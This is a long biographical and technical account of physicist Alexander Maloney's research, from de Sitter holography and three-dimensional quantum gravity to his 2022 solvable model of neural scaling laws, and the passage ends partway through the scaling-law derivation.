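# Alexander Maloney: a theoretical physicist's career, from quantum gravity to neural scaling laws

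## Education and early research, 1998 to 2007

Alexander Maloney is a theoretical physicist who works on quantum gravity, the attempt to describe gravity using quantum mechanics. Most of his papers concern black holes, the quantum structure of space-time and a family of highly symmetric theories called two-dimensional conformal field theories. He taught at McGill University in Montreal from 2007 until 2024, when he left for Syracuse University in New York State. Machine-learning researchers are more likely to know him for "A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws", a 2022 paper with Daniel A. Roberts and James Sully.

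According to his Aspen Center for Physics profile, Maloney left Stanford University in 1998 with a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in mathematics, and completed his doctorate in physics at Harvard in 2003. *Harvard PhD Theses in Physics, 2001-* lists his thesis as *Time-Dependent Backgrounds of String Theory* and his adviser as the string theorist Andrew Strominger. The two were working together by November 1999, when they and Marcus Spradlin, another of Strominger's students, released *Superconformal Multi-Black Hole Moduli Spaces in Four Dimensions*. After Harvard, Maloney held postdoctoral posts at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The institute's 2006–07 directory lists him as coming from Stanford to work on string theory and quantum gravity, mainly as they apply to cosmology and black holes. He probably stayed for one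 academic year, since he joined McGill in 2007.

### The ideas behind the work

Entropy counts, on a logarithmic scale, the microscopic arrangements a system can have while looking the same from outside. In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has an entropy too, equal to a quarter of the area $A$ of its horizon, the surface from behind which nothing returns:

$$S = \frac{A}{4G}$$

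Here $G$ is Newton's constant, and the other constants are set to one. The formula is odd because entropy normally grows with a system's volume, and because Einstein's theory describes a black hole by a few numbers, such as its mass and spin, which leaves no arrangements to count. A quantum theory of gravity should identify the arrangements that the entropy counts.

String theory is the best-developed candidate for such a theory. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, and one of the vibrations behaves like the particle of gravity. The most widely used version needs ten dimensions of space and time, six of which must curl up too small to see. It also contains branes, extended surfaces on which strings can end.

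Holography is the proposal that a theory of gravity in a region of space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. Juan Maldacena conjectured the best-understood case, AdS/CFT. *Classification of inflationary models and constraints on fundamental physics* (2016) describes the conjecture as pairing gravity in anti-de Sitter space (AdS), which is negatively curved, with a conformal field theory (CFT) in one fewer dimension. When strong interactions make calculations hard in one theory, physicists can do them easily in the other.

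A conformal field theory (CFT) is a quantum field theory that looks the same at every length scale. For example, in a magnet at the exact temperature where it loses its magnetism, the pattern of fluctuations has the same statistics at every magnification. In two dimensions, the symmetry is large enough to determine many quantities by itself. The central charge $c$ roughly measures how much in the theory can fluctuate, and John Cardy's formula gives the number of high-energy states from $c$ and the energy.

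To count states physicists often start from the partition function, a weighted sum over all states of a system:

$$Z(\beta) = \sum_n e^{-\beta E_n}$$

$E_n$ is the energy of state $n$ and $\beta$ is one over the temperature. At low temperatures only the lowest-energy states contribute, and more states contribute as the temperature rises. The values of $Z$ at all temperatures determine the energy levels, and the entropy follows by differentiation.

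In the 1950s, physicists studying heavy atomic nuclei, whose energy levels were too complicated to compute one by one, began to replace the true equations with a random matrix, a large square table of randomly drawn numbers. The matrix's eigenvalues represent the energy levels and follow statistical laws that depend very little on how the individual entries are drawn. An average over many such matrices (an ensemble average) can often be computed even when a single matrix is too difficult to analyze. Maloney has used ensemble averages in both gravity and machine learning.

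A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes on a set of examples. Its test loss is its average error on other examples. Neural scaling laws describe how, over a wide range of sizes, the test loss falls as a power of the number of parameters or training examples, so each doubling cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same fraction. Experimenters found these laws by measurement, without a theory that predicted them.

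### Why an expanding universe is harder

AdS/CFT applies to anti-de Sitter space, which has a negative cosmological constant (the energy of empty space). But the expansion of the real universe is speeding up, which points to a positive constant. Much of Maloney's early work is about de Sitter space, an idealised empty universe with a positive constant.

One difficulty is that de Sitter space has no spatial edge. Anti-de Sitter space has one, infinitely far away, and time runs along it, so an ordinary quantum theory can be defined there. The only boundaries of de Sitter space are the infinite past and the infinite future, and a theory placed on either has no time of its own. In 2001 Strominger proposed that holography holds in de Sitter space anyway, and called the proposal dS/CFT. Bousso, Maloney and Strominger acknowledged at the start of *Conformal Vacua and Entropy in de Sitter Space*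 (2001) that nobody had derived it from string theory.

String theory had no fully satisfactory de Sitter solution. In *de Sitter Space in Non-Critical String Theory*, Maloney, Silverstein and Strominger (2002) attributed this to the fact that de Sitter space cannot have unbroken supersymmetry. Supersymmetry is a symmetry between the two basic kinds of particle that makes many quantum corrections cancel, and physicists use it to keep their calculations reliable. Without it, de Sitter solutions are likely to be isolated, meaning that they lack moduli, the free parameters a theorist could adjust to make interactions weak enough for safe approximation.

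A horizon also surrounds every observer in de Sitter space, because light from far enough away never reaches them. Like a black hole's horizon, it has an entropy equal to a quarter of its area, which raises the same question of what the entropy counts.

### An entropy match in three dimensions

Bousso and his co-authors calculated how a single massive field behaves in de Sitter space, without using string theory. They then asked what a theory on the boundary would have to reproduce.

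De Sitter space has many possible vacua, because the definition of a vacuum, a state without particles, is partly a matter of choice in a curved, changing space. Bousso and colleagues studied a family of vacua, labelled by a complex number $\alpha$, that all respect the symmetries of de Sitter space. Only one of them, the Euclidean vacuum, resembles ordinary empty space at very short distances. It is also the only one in which a particle detector registers exactly thermal radiation. They also took the known anti-de Sitter result and continued it mathematically into de Sitter space. The result matched none of the known vacua, which is fairly strong evidence against applying AdS/CFT to de Sitter space in this way.

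An observer at the "south pole" of three-dimensional de Sitter space detects thermal radiation because they can interact with only the southern part of the space, not the matching northern part. In the Euclidean vacuum, each southern vibration of frequency $\omega$ has a northern partner, and the two always hold the same number $n$ of quanta, with an amplitude proportional to $e^{-\pi\omega n}$. Squaring the amplitude and summing over the unseen northern states gives the southern observer's probabilities, which are proportional to $e^{-2\pi\omega n}$. This is the standard thermal distribution at temperature $1/2\pi\ell$, where $\ell$ is the radius of the space (set to one in the exponents). The state of the whole space is still pure, meaning that it has no entropy.

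They then fed this temperature into Cardy's formula, together with the central charge $c = 3\ell/2G$ that Strominger had obtained from the symmetries of the space. For empty de Sitter space the formula gives

$$S = \frac{\pi c}{3} = \frac{\pi \ell}{2G}$$

In three dimensions the horizon is a circle of length $2\pi\ell$, and a quarter of that length divided by $G$ is also $\pi\ell/2G$. The agreement held when they added a particle of any mass and spin.

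The paper calls this "highly suggestive numerology", and the label seems right. The match holds for every mass and spin, which is hard to attribute to chance. But Cardy's formula applies to unitary theories, where probabilities always add up to one, and the boundary theory of de Sitter space is probably not unitary. The natural state of that theory is also pure, so it has no entropy to compare. The three physicists could not find what "summing over the unseen north" would mean on the boundary. Both inputs, the central charge and the temperature, also come from the gravity side, so nobody has counted any states.

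### A candidate universe from extra dimensions

The 2002 paper with Eva Silverstein went after the missing solution. Its starting point is string theory in more than ten dimensions, where flat space with constant interaction strength is no longer a solution and the surplus dimensions contribute positive energy. The authors rolled up all but $d$ of the $D$ dimensions in a way that removes the moduli. What remains is the dilaton $\phi$, a field whose value sets the strength of string interactions, $e^{\phi}$. Its energy is

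$$U(\phi) = e^{4\phi/(d-2)}\left(a - b\,e^{\phi} + c\,e^{2\phi}\right)$$

The coefficient $a$ comes from the surplus dimensions. The term with $b$ comes from orientifold planes, which have negative tension. The coefficient $c$, which is unrelated to the central charge, comes mostly from fluxes, fields that thread the rolled-up dimensions in whole-number units. When $c = b^2/4a$, the bracket is a perfect square and the energy has a minimum at exactly zero. A slightly larger $c$ lifts the minimum above zero, which makes a de Sitter universe, but if $c$ is too large the minimum disappears. With four large dimensions, this happens when $c$ is one eighth larger than $b^2/4a$.

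Since fluxes come in whole units, $c$ changes in steps, which limit how small the cosmological constant can be. A larger $D$ allows a smaller constant because there are about $2^D$ independent fluxes to combine. With four large dimensions, the smallest positive constant shrinks roughly as $2^{-D}$. Silverstein's earlier model, in twelve dimensions, had a small but fixed interaction strength of about 0.11. In the new model, the interaction strength before the extra dimensions are rolled up can be as small as one likes.

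However, $2^D$ fluxes mean about $2^D$ kinds of field, and the combined effect of that many fields could make the true interactions strong and eliminate the minimum. Maloney and colleagues admitted that they did not know the right expansion parameter, so their solutions are only candidates. Researchers still cite the paper, as in *de Sitter in String Theory vs. Gibbons & Hawking* (2026).

A second worry was that a de Sitter universe can in principle decay by tunneling to flat space through a bubble that forms and expands. The higher the energy barrier, the greater the tension of the bubble's wall. Above a critical tension, the wall would lie beyond the observer's horizon. The standard formula then describes the entire visible universe vanishing, and for some tensions a higher barrier makes this *more* likely. Maloney and his coauthors argued that such processes should be excluded. If they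 did occur, an observer could learn about conditions behind the horizon by waiting to see whether the universe decayed. Moreover, at the critical tension the expected wait is about $e^{S}$, where $S$ is the entropy of the horizon. This equals the recurrence time, on which a finite system returns close to where it began, and no detector could last that long.

So a de Sitter universe behind a high enough barrier may be stable against decay to flat space, though the authors stressed that nobody understood de Sitter quantum gravity well enough to be certain. In their own model, however, single branes can form bubbles with tension far below the critical value, which allow the universe to decay to a smaller positive cosmological constant or to a negative one.

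### Temperature without equilibrium

De Sitter space is one example of a background that changes with time. The third paper, *S-Brane Thermodynamics* (Maloney, Strominger and Yin, 2003), studies strings on a simpler example, an s-brane, which is an unstable brane that forms and then decays. One would not expect these strings to have a temperature, since temperature is a property of systems that have settled down.

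Maloney and his coauthors found that the brane can have a temperature even though it changes with time. In string units, the interaction that describes the brane varies as $\lambda\cosh t$, which repeats whenever $t$ shifts by $2\pi i$. Correlations in thermal systems also repeat in imaginary time, with a period of one over the temperature. This shared periodicity made it possible to construct exactly thermal states on the brane at temperatures $1/(2\pi n)$ for any positive whole number $n$. A detector on a brane that forms with no strings on it measures a temperature of $1/(4\pi)$, the case $n = 2$. Black holes and de Sitter space owe their temperatures to the same kind of periodicity.

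$1/4\pi$ is also the Hagedorn temperature, at which the number of string states grows so fast that the usual approximations fail. Maloney and his coauthors avoided this problem by setting the interactions between strings to zero, and left open what removes the divergence in general. The divergence disappears at the special value $\lambda = 1/2$, where the s-brane reduces to a row of branes at imaginary times. The long-range force between one of these and an ordinary brane is 11/12 of the force between two ordinary branes.

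### An inflating region inside anti-de Sitter space

By 2005 other theorists had built de Sitter solutions in different ways, and string theory seemed to have an enormous number of them. In *Inflation in AdS/CFT*, Maloney and five coauthors (Freivogel, Hubeny et al., 2005) assumed that such solutions exist and asked whether AdS/CFT, the reliable form of holography, could describe inflation, the very rapid expansion that cosmologists think occurred in the early universe. They considered a bubble of de Sitter space inside anti-de Sitter space. Seen from the boundary, every such bubble collapses into a black hole. If the bubble starts out large enough, an inflating region forms behind the black hole's horizon.

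The de Sitter entropy of the inflating region can exceed the entropy of the black hole that contains it, so the boundary theory seems to have too few states to describe the region. Freivogel and colleagues argued that the boundary theory does not need that many states, because it is in a mixed state that contains only the statistics left after summing over everything behind the horizon. The hidden region can be large and still add little entropy, as long as its links to the outside are weak.

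This operation had no boundary meaning in the 2001 paper, but it does have one in anti-de Sitter space. It also bears on an old speculation that someone might create a universe in a laboratory. A collision experiment starts in a pure state, and quantum mechanics never turns a pure state into a mixed one. If the argument is right, no collision can produce an inflating region, even by tunnelling.

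## Quantum gravity at McGill, 2007 to 2024

Maloney joined McGill's physics faculty in 2007. He was an associate professor and William Dawson Scholar there. He was also James McGill Professor of Physics and held the Sir William Macdonald Chair. According to Syracuse University, he received a Simons Fellowship in Theoretical Physics in 2013 and, at McGill, the John David Jackson Award for excellence in teaching.

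Much of his research in these years concerned anti-de Sitter space, where holography is better established than in de Sitter space. He often worked in only three dimensions, two of space and one of time.

### Gravity in three dimensions

In three dimensions, Einstein's equations completely fix the curvature of empty space, so there are no gravitational waves. If the cosmological constant is negative, every empty region looks like a piece of anti-de Sitter space, and solutions differ only in how the pieces join. These simplifications remove most of what makes calculations in quantum gravity hard.

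Yet some of these solutions are black holes. The BTZ black hole has a horizon, a temperature and the usual entropy, so physicists still have to explain what that entropy counts. Gravity also has excitations at the edge of the space, called boundary gravitons. J. David Brown and Marc Henneaux had shown that the symmetry at the edge is that of a two-dimensional CFT with central charge $c = 3\ell/2G$, where $\ell$ is the radius of curvature.

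### The sum over geometries

Maloney and Witten (2007), in *Quantum Gravity Partition Functions in Three Dimensions*, tried to compute the exact energy levels of pure gravity, meaning gravity with no matter at all. They wanted the partition function

$$Z(\beta,\theta) = \mathrm{Tr}\, e^{-\beta H - i\theta J}$$

This is the earlier weighted sum over states, with an extra variable $\theta$ that separates states by their angular momentum $J$. Here $H$ is the energy.

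Physicists can compute such a sum without knowing the states. They make time imaginary, bend it into a circle of length $\beta$, and add up $e^{-I}$ over all geometries with the required boundary, where $I$ is the action of the geometry. Here the boundary is a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for space and one for time. A complex number $\tau$ describes its shape. The real part of $\tau$ is $\theta/2\pi$, and the imaginary part, written $y$ below, is $\beta/2\pi$.

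Nobody knows how to add up all geometries, so Maloney and Witten included the ones that solve Einstein's equations, along with the quantum fluctuations around each. They required each geometry to be smooth and to have no boundary other than the torus. This excluded a solution with a second end, where loops shrink below the Planck length and the approximation fails. It also excluded solutions with a cone-shaped singularity, which is the path of a massive particle.

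The remaining solutions are all solid tori, or filled-in doughnuts. They differ in which loop on the surface can shrink to a point through the interior. The geometry is anti-de Sitter space containing a hot gas if the circle of space shrinks, and the BTZ black hole if the circle of time does. Other loops wind around both circles. There is one solution for each pair of whole numbers with no common factor, and changing the sign of both numbers gives the same solution.

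The hot gas contributes

$$Z_0(\tau) = |q|^{-2k}\prod_{n=2}^{\infty}\frac{1}{|1-q^n|^2}, \qquad q = e^{2\pi i\tau}, \qquad k = \frac{c}{24} = \frac{\ell}{16G}$$

The first factor comes from empty space, which has energy $-2k$, and the product counts the boundary gravitons. Symmetry fixes the energies of these states once $c$ is known, so the formula has no further corrections in perturbation theory. Giombi, Maloney and Yin later confirmed the formula by direct calculation in *One-loop Partition Functions of 3D Gravity* (2008).

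Every other solid torus is the same shape with its loops relabelled, so its contribution is $Z_0(\gamma\tau)$, where $\gamma$ is the relabelling. The total is the sum of $Z_0(\gamma\tau)$ over all the solid tori.

This sum is infinite, because the terms shrink too slowly. Maloney and Witten replaced a power of 1/2 in each term by a variable $s$, computed the sum for $s > 1$, where it converges, and continued the answer back to $s = 1/2$. They also checked this against a combination of the sum and its derivatives that converges without any adjustment. The result was

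$$Z = Z_0 + \frac{1}{|\eta(\tau)|^2}\left(-6 + \frac{(\pi^3-6\pi)(11+24k)}{9\,\zeta(3)}\,\frac{1}{y} + \dots\right)$$

where $\eta$ is a standard function (the Dedekind eta function) and $\zeta(3)$ is about 1.2.

If $Z$ counts the states of an ordinary quantum system, it has to be a sum of terms $e^{-\beta E}$, each multiplied by the number of states with energy $E$. The formula fails this test in two ways:

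- At energy $-1/12$, just below the point where black holes begin, the number of states is $-6$. The calculation splits $Z_0$ into four similar pieces. After the sum over geometries, two of these contribute $-1$ each and the other two contribute $-2$ each.
- The remaining corrections are powers of $1/y$, and so of $1/\beta$. One gets $1/\beta$ by integrating $e^{-\beta E}$ over a continuous range of energies, not by adding up separate levels. But $Z$ can be finite at every temperature only if there are finitely many states below any given energy.

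Maloney and Witten showed that the problem would remain if the sum were made finite in a different way, as long as the answer was consistent with the convergent combination.

### Ways out

They did not know which assumption had failed. The simplest explanation was that pure three-dimensional gravity does not exist as a quantum theory and needs matter to be consistent. String theory provides many consistent three-dimensional theories with matter, but there may be no natural smallest one.

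Alternatively, the sum could be missing contributions. The string-theory models contain cosmic strings, and in some models a string can grow to any size with only a finite amount of energy. The spectrum is then continuous above a certain energy, and the true partition function is infinite. Maloney and Witten called this speculative, and mentioned it partly to show how wide the range of possible missing contributions was.

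They spent longer on complex geometries, in which distances can be complex numbers. Each solid torus contributes a function of $\tau$ times a function of its complex conjugate, one for waves moving left around the boundary and one for waves moving right. The sum over tori no longer has this product form, but Witten's *Three-Dimensional Gravity Revisited* (2007) had proposed that the exact partition function does. One can restore the product by choosing the loops for the left-moving and right-moving parts independently, and the result can then be a valid count of states.

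This idea had some support. When $G$ is small and the temperature is real, an ordinary geometry always dominates the doubled sum, so the extra terms are consistent with the known physics. A partition function of this form also reproduces the black hole entropy and a series of smaller corrections to it. However, the extra terms have complex actions, and Maloney and Witten could not find a convincing set of complex solutions to produce them. They also cited a technical argument that the boundary theories needed for Witten's proposal may not exist.

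### Averaging over theories

A different explanation came from Jackiw–Teitelboim (JT) gravity, a simple two-dimensional model. In the usual form of AdS/CFT, a theory of gravity is equivalent to one boundary theory. JT gravity is instead equivalent to an ensemble of random matrices, so its partition function is an average over many quantum systems. Maloney later applied the same kind of mathematics to neural networks.

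A continuous spectrum is no longer a problem if $Z$ is an average over many systems. Each system has separate energy levels, but the levels differ from system to system, so averaging produces a continuous spectrum. *A measure on the space of CFTs and pure 3D gravity* (2025) describes this as the natural reading of the 2007 result in hindsight. The negative number of states is still a problem, since an average of positive numbers cannot be negative.

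The average of $Z(\beta_1)Z(\beta_2)$ generally differs from the product of the two averages, because both factors are computed for the same randomly chosen system. In gravity, the difference comes from wormholes, geometries that connect two separate boundaries.

Testing this in three dimensions would ideally mean averaging over all suitable two-dimensional CFTs, but nobody has a list of them. In *Averaging Over Narain Moduli Space*, Maloney and Witten (2020) chose a family that they could describe completely. Each member describes a string moving on a $D$-dimensional torus, and the parameters of the theory are the size and shape of the torus and the value of a constant background field. The space of parameters has a natural measure, which determines how much weight each region gets in the average. For $D = 1$, where the torus is a circle, the total weight is infinite, so there is no average.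 The average partition function is finite when $D$ is greater than 2.

The partition function of one of these theories depends on the parameters through a sum over the string's momentum and the number of times it winds around the torus. This sum obeys a differential equation that relates changes in $\tau$ to changes in the parameters. Averaging over the parameters eliminates the second part, which leaves an equation in $\tau$ alone. Only one function satisfies it and also has the right symmetry and the right behaviour at low temperature:

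$$\langle Z(\tau)\rangle = \frac{E_{D/2}(\tau)}{y^{D/2}\,|\eta(\tau)|^{2D}} = \sum_{\gamma}\frac{1}{|\eta(\gamma\tau)|^{2D}}$$

Number theorists know this equation as the Siegel–Weil formula. $E_{D/2}$ is an Eisenstein series, a sum over pairs of whole numbers with no common factor. The same pairs labelled the solid tori in 2007. Each term on the right is the partition function of a solid torus containing a gas of $D$ kinds of "boundary photon", so the average over boundary theories exactly equals a sum over geometries.

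Unlike the 2007 sum, this one converges without any adjustment when $D > 2$, because the power is $D/2$ instead of 1/2. It also gives no negative numbers of states, because it is an average of genuine partition functions. Afkhami-Jeddi, Cohn, Hartman and Tajdini studied the same average at the same time.

But the gravity side uses a theory resembling Chern–Simons theory instead of Einstein's, and this theory probably has no independent gravitational field. Chern–Simons theory describes fields similar to electromagnetism and does not involve distances. It makes sense on any single three-dimensional space and gives no reason to sum over spaces. Maloney and Witten admitted that they had little justification for including only solid tori and the analogous spaces for more complicated boundaries.

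The geometric picture is also less clear when there are two separate boundaries. The formula then contains terms that connect them, as wormholes would. The connecting term that Maloney and Witten worked out is smaller than the unconnected part by a factor of at least $3^{D/2}$. However, infinitely many spaces correspond to each such term, and the formula does not distinguish between them. The averages of high powers of $Z$ are also infinite. On a torus, the average of $Z^N$ is finite only when $N < D - 1$. Maloney and Witten suggested that the gravity theory may need contributions that their sum does not include.

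### Averaging for Einstein's gravity

In *Semiclassical 3D gravity as an average of large-c CFTs* (2022), Chandra, Collier, Maloney and a colleague returned to Einstein's theory. They still had no list of CFTs to average over, so they averaged over the numbers that define a CFT.

These numbers are the energies of the theory's states and the operator product expansion (OPE) coefficients $c_{ijk}$, which determine how strongly any three of the theory's operators are correlated. In a consistent CFT, they must all satisfy an infinite set of equations called the bootstrap.

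Chandra and colleagues chose a spectrum like that of gravity, with a vacuum, possibly a few heavy particles, and a continuous range of black hole states whose density follows Cardy's formula. They drew the OPE coefficients at random from a bell curve with mean zero. The variance of each coefficient is $C_0(h_1, h_2, h_3)\,C_0(\bar h_1, \bar h_2, \bar h_3)$, where $C_0$ is a known function and $h_i$ and $\bar h_i$ are the left-moving and right-moving parts of the three operators' energies. The bootstrap equations determine the function $C_0$ for heavy operators in any CFT.

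For example, a boundary can consist of two spheres, each with the same three particles attached. The average of $c_{123}$ is zero but the average of its square is not, so the two spheres together give a nonzero result even though each alone gives zero. In gravity, a wormhole joins the two spheres, with the three particles running through it, and its action reproduces the variance when $c$ is large. The agreement extends to a large class of wormholes with two boundaries, including ones whose ends have different shapes. For wormholes without particles, the first quantum corrections also match.

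The particles in this model interact only through gravity, but a wormhole that begins and ends in the same space produces what looks like a direct interaction between them. The strength of this interaction is random, with mean zero and the variance above. Sidney Coleman, and separately Steven Giddings and Andrew Strominger, had proposed decades earlier that wormholes would make the constants of nature random in this way, and in this model one can calculate the effect.

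The evidence is strong for what it covers, but the ensemble does not consist of actual theories. Chandra and colleagues imposed only some of the bootstrap equations, and only approximately, and they thought that most random draws might not correspond to any consistent theory. The black hole states do not have the whole-number spins they would have in a real CFT. For wormholes with more than two boundaries, Chandra and colleagues made a prediction and checked it in one limit.

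The paper also does not solve the problem of the negative states. It starts from Cardy's density, which is positive, and leaves out most of the 2007 sum. Leaving out those terms is a good approximation over a limited range of $\tau$.

### What became of the negative states

Most attempts to remove the negative states add geometries to the sum. In *Pure Gravity and Conical Defects* (2020), Maloney and two coauthors added back some of the cone-shaped solutions that he and Witten had set aside. Other physicists have added "off-shell" geometries, which do not solve Einstein's equations but can still contribute. *Surgery and statistics in 3d gravity* (2025) calculates such contributions to the average density of states and finds them exponentially small when $c$ is large.

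*A solvable model of 3d quantum gravity* (2026) tests the idea in a simplified theory where the complete sum is known. The smallest version has the same partition function as the Ising model, a standard model of a magnet. In larger versions, summing over the solid tori alone gives a negative density of states, and including the other spaces makes it positive.

In *What's the Matter with 3D Gravity?* (2026), Bourne, Fliss and Knighton treat the negative density as addressed by the off-shell geometries, and the continuous spectrum as strong evidence for an ensemble. There is less agreement about which ensemble it is. *3D Gravity and Chaos in CFTs with Fermions* (2026) describes the ensemble's precise nature as largely unknown. The 2025 paper on the space of CFTs proposes averaging over all CFTs whose central charge lies in a narrow window, and examines how far this average could match pure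 gravity.

The purpose of the sum is clearer. *A universal sum over topologies in 3d gravity* (2026) explains that each solid torus singles out one loop on the boundary, but a CFT's partition function must treat all such loops alike. Adding up all the tori restores this symmetry.

Bourne and colleagues conclude that pure three-dimensional gravity is probably an approximate, averaged description of some deeper theory. This is close to the first explanation Maloney and Witten offered in 2007, that pure gravity is not a complete quantum theory by itself. Bourne and colleagues also take the obvious next step of adding matter, but the single field they add does not make the energy levels discrete.

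### The Kerr black hole

Maloney also worked on Kerr black holes, the rotating kind found in nature. Theorists had conjectured that an extreme Kerr black hole, which spins as fast as its mass $M$ allows, is equivalent to a two-dimensional CFT with left and right central charges of $12J$, where $J$ is its angular momentum. In *Hidden Conformal Symmetry of the Kerr Black Hole* (2010), Castro, Maloney and Strominger proposed that this holds for every mass and spin. The space near the horizon loses its conformal symmetry when the spin is below the maximum, but they found that the equation for low-frequency waves around the black hole keeps it. This symmetry is only local, because a full turn around the axis leads back to the same point, which breaks the symmetry in the way that two temperatures would. The temperature is $M^2/2\pi J$ for left-moving waves and $\sqrt{M^4-J^2}/2\pi J$ for right-moving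 waves. With these temperatures, Cardy's formula gives an entropy of $2\pi(M^2+\sqrt{M^4-J^2})$, which is a quarter of the horizon's area (in units where $G = 1$). The known probabilities for the black hole to absorb a wave also have the form that a CFT requires. However, they assumed that the central charge stays at $12J$ away from the extreme case, and they cautioned that they had not derived the equivalence. *Hidden Conformal Symmetries of Five-Dimensional Black Holes* (2010) reports the same three kinds of evidence (symmetry, entropy and absorption), to varying degrees, for black holes in five dimensions, but notes that the assumption about the central charge is justified only by its success. As with the de Sitter match of 2001, the entropy was matched without counting any states.

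## The move into machine learning and the 2022 scaling-law model

In October 2022, Maloney, Roberts and Sully published *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper far from Maloney's usual subjects. They asked why a neural network's test loss falls as a power law when the network or its training set grows. They built a statistical model that can be solved with random matrix theory, and its loss follows much the same curve as that of large language models.

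### The three authors

Roberts and Sully also came from black hole physics. Roberts had studied how quickly black holes scramble information. Sully was one of four physicists who argued in 2012 that anyone falling into an old enough black hole might burn up at its horizon. He had also worked alongside Maloney at McGill, where he was in the physics department when he, Karch and colleagues published *Boundary Kinematic Space* (2017), a paper on holography.

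By 2022 Sully was affiliated with the University of British Columbia and the AI company Anthropic, and Roberts with MIT and the software company Salesforce. Roberts had already moved into the theory of neural networks. He and the physicist Sho Yaida wrote *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a book that applies the methods of theoretical physics to them. The scaling-law paper's acknowledgments thank Yaida for taking part in the early stages of the project, and Eva Silverstein, Maloney's coauthor on the 2002 de Sitter paper, for discussions.

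Roberts presented the work at Harvard on 26 August 2022, in a talk also titled *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, and described it as a forthcoming paper with Maloney and Sully. The published version marks all three as equal contributors.

### The formula they wanted to explain

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text. They found that one formula fitted the test loss:

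$$L(N,T) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_T} + \frac{T_c}{T}\right]^{\alpha_T}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ is the amount of training data, and the other four symbols are constants fitted to the measurements.

If the network is very large, the first term is negligible and the loss falls as a power law, $T^{-\alpha_T}$. But if $N$ stays fixed while $T$ keeps growing, the second term becomes negligible and the loss levels off at $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, after which only a larger network can reduce it. Likewise, if $T$ stays fixed while $N$ keeps growing, the loss levels off until more data is added. To keep the loss from leveling off, one has to increase both, with $N$ growing as $T^{\alpha_T/\alpha_N}$.

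The OpenAI group measured a ratio $\alpha_T/\alpha_N$ above one, so networks should grow faster than their training sets. In 2022 the DeepMind team behind the language model Chinchilla trained its networks for longer and on more data, and found equal exponents, which means that networks and training sets should grow in proportion.

The formula does not show which kinds of data produce a power law, or how far it continues.

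### Power laws in the data

Suppose each example in a dataset is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The covariance matrix records how every pair of these numbers varies together across the dataset. Its eigenvalues, called the spectrum, measure how much the data varies along each of a set of independent directions.

Maloney and colleagues computed the spectra of two standard datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each. WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles, and they represented each word or piece of a word by 768 numbers. In both, from about the tenth eigenvalue onward, the spectrum was close to a power law,

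$$\lambda_i \propto \frac{1}{i^{\,1+\alpha}}$$

until it dropped sharply near the end.

In some datasets, a few directions hold most of the variation, and one can treat the rest as noise. The spectrum then has a gap between the large eigenvalues and the small ones. In a power-law spectrum, which has no such gap, each direction matters a little less than the one before, but there is no cutoff after which the rest are noise, so a network that learns more directions can keep improving.

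However, the number of nonzero eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of examples or the number of input values per example, whichever is smaller. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images but only 3,072 values per image, so it was unclear what a network could gain from more than 3,072 images.

To find out, they applied two kinds of random map to 15,000 of the images. In the first, which was linear, each new feature was a random weighted sum of the pixels. This added only zeros to the spectrum, because weighted sums of the same 3,072 numbers contain nothing new. The second map took the same sums and replaced every negative result with zero, a step called the ReLU, which is one of the simplest nonlinear operations in neural networks. With this map, the power law continued past 3,072, and its length depended on the number of features or the number of examples, whichever was smaller.

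The ReLU also lowered $\alpha$ slightly, so the loss fell more slowly. Maloney and his coauthors conjectured that better network designs better preserve the power law, but did not test this.

### Building the model

A nonlinear map from a few inputs to many features is hard to analyse. The three physicists replaced it with a linear map in the other direction, from a very large hidden space down to a smaller number of features. The model has four parts:

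1. Each example consists of $M$ latent features $x_I$. They are Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance $\lambda_I = \lambda_+ I^{-(1+\alpha)}$, which builds in the power law.
2. The correct answer for each example is $y = \sum_I w_I x_I$, where the weights $w_I$ are random. Every latent feature affects the answer, so the task gets harder as $M$ grows. The authors wanted this because predicting text also seems to have no end of detail to learn.
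3. The learner does not see the latent features. It sees $N$ random features $\varphi_j = \sum_I u_{jI} x_I$, where the weights $u_{jI}$ are random and never change.
4. The learner predicts $y$ with a weighted sum of its features. It chooses the weights $\theta_j$ by ridge regression on $T$ examples, which means minimising

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\text{examples}}\Big(\sum_j \theta_j\varphi_j - y\Big)^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_j\theta_j^2$$

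The ridge parameter $\gamma$ penalises large weights, which keeps the learner from fitting quirks of its training examples. The OpenAI group had prevented this overfitting by stopping training early.

$N$ is the number of features here, but the number of parameters in the 2020 formula. These numbers are not the same in general. For example, a single ReLU layer with $N$ features has $N$ parameters for each input dimension. The justification for equating them is that an extremely wide network, trained in the usual way, behaves like a linear regression with one feature per parameter. Real language models are not in this limit, because their features change during training.

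The authors also tested the model with parts removed. If all the latent features have the same variance, the loss falls linearly, not as a power law, as examples are added. If the learner sees the latent features directly, the loss follows a power law in $T$ but has no plateau. In that case, adding features also makes the task harder, because the answer depends on all of them. So the model needs both the power-law spectrum and a separation between the latent features and the learner's own.

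### Averaging with planar diagrams

Ridge regression has an exact solution, so no training is needed, but the solution is difficult to work with because it contains the inverse of a random matrix, $(\gamma I + \varphi\varphi^{\mathsf T})^{-1}$, where $\varphi$ is the table of all features for all training examples. Maloney had averaged over theories in his work on gravity. Here he and his coauthors wanted to average the test loss over datasets and random features.

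They first expanded the inverse in powers of $1/\gamma$. Each term is then a product of Gaussian numbers, and the average of such a product is a sum over all the ways of pairing up its factors. For example, averaging over the data gives

$$\langle(\varphi\varphi^{\mathsf T})^2\rangle = T^2\,\Omega^2 + T\,\Omega^2 + T\,\Omega\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Omega$$

where $\Omega$ is the covariance matrix of the features. There is one term for each of the three ways to pair four factors. Later terms in the expansion have far more pairings, so physicists keep track of them with Feynman diagrams, in which lines connect the paired factors.

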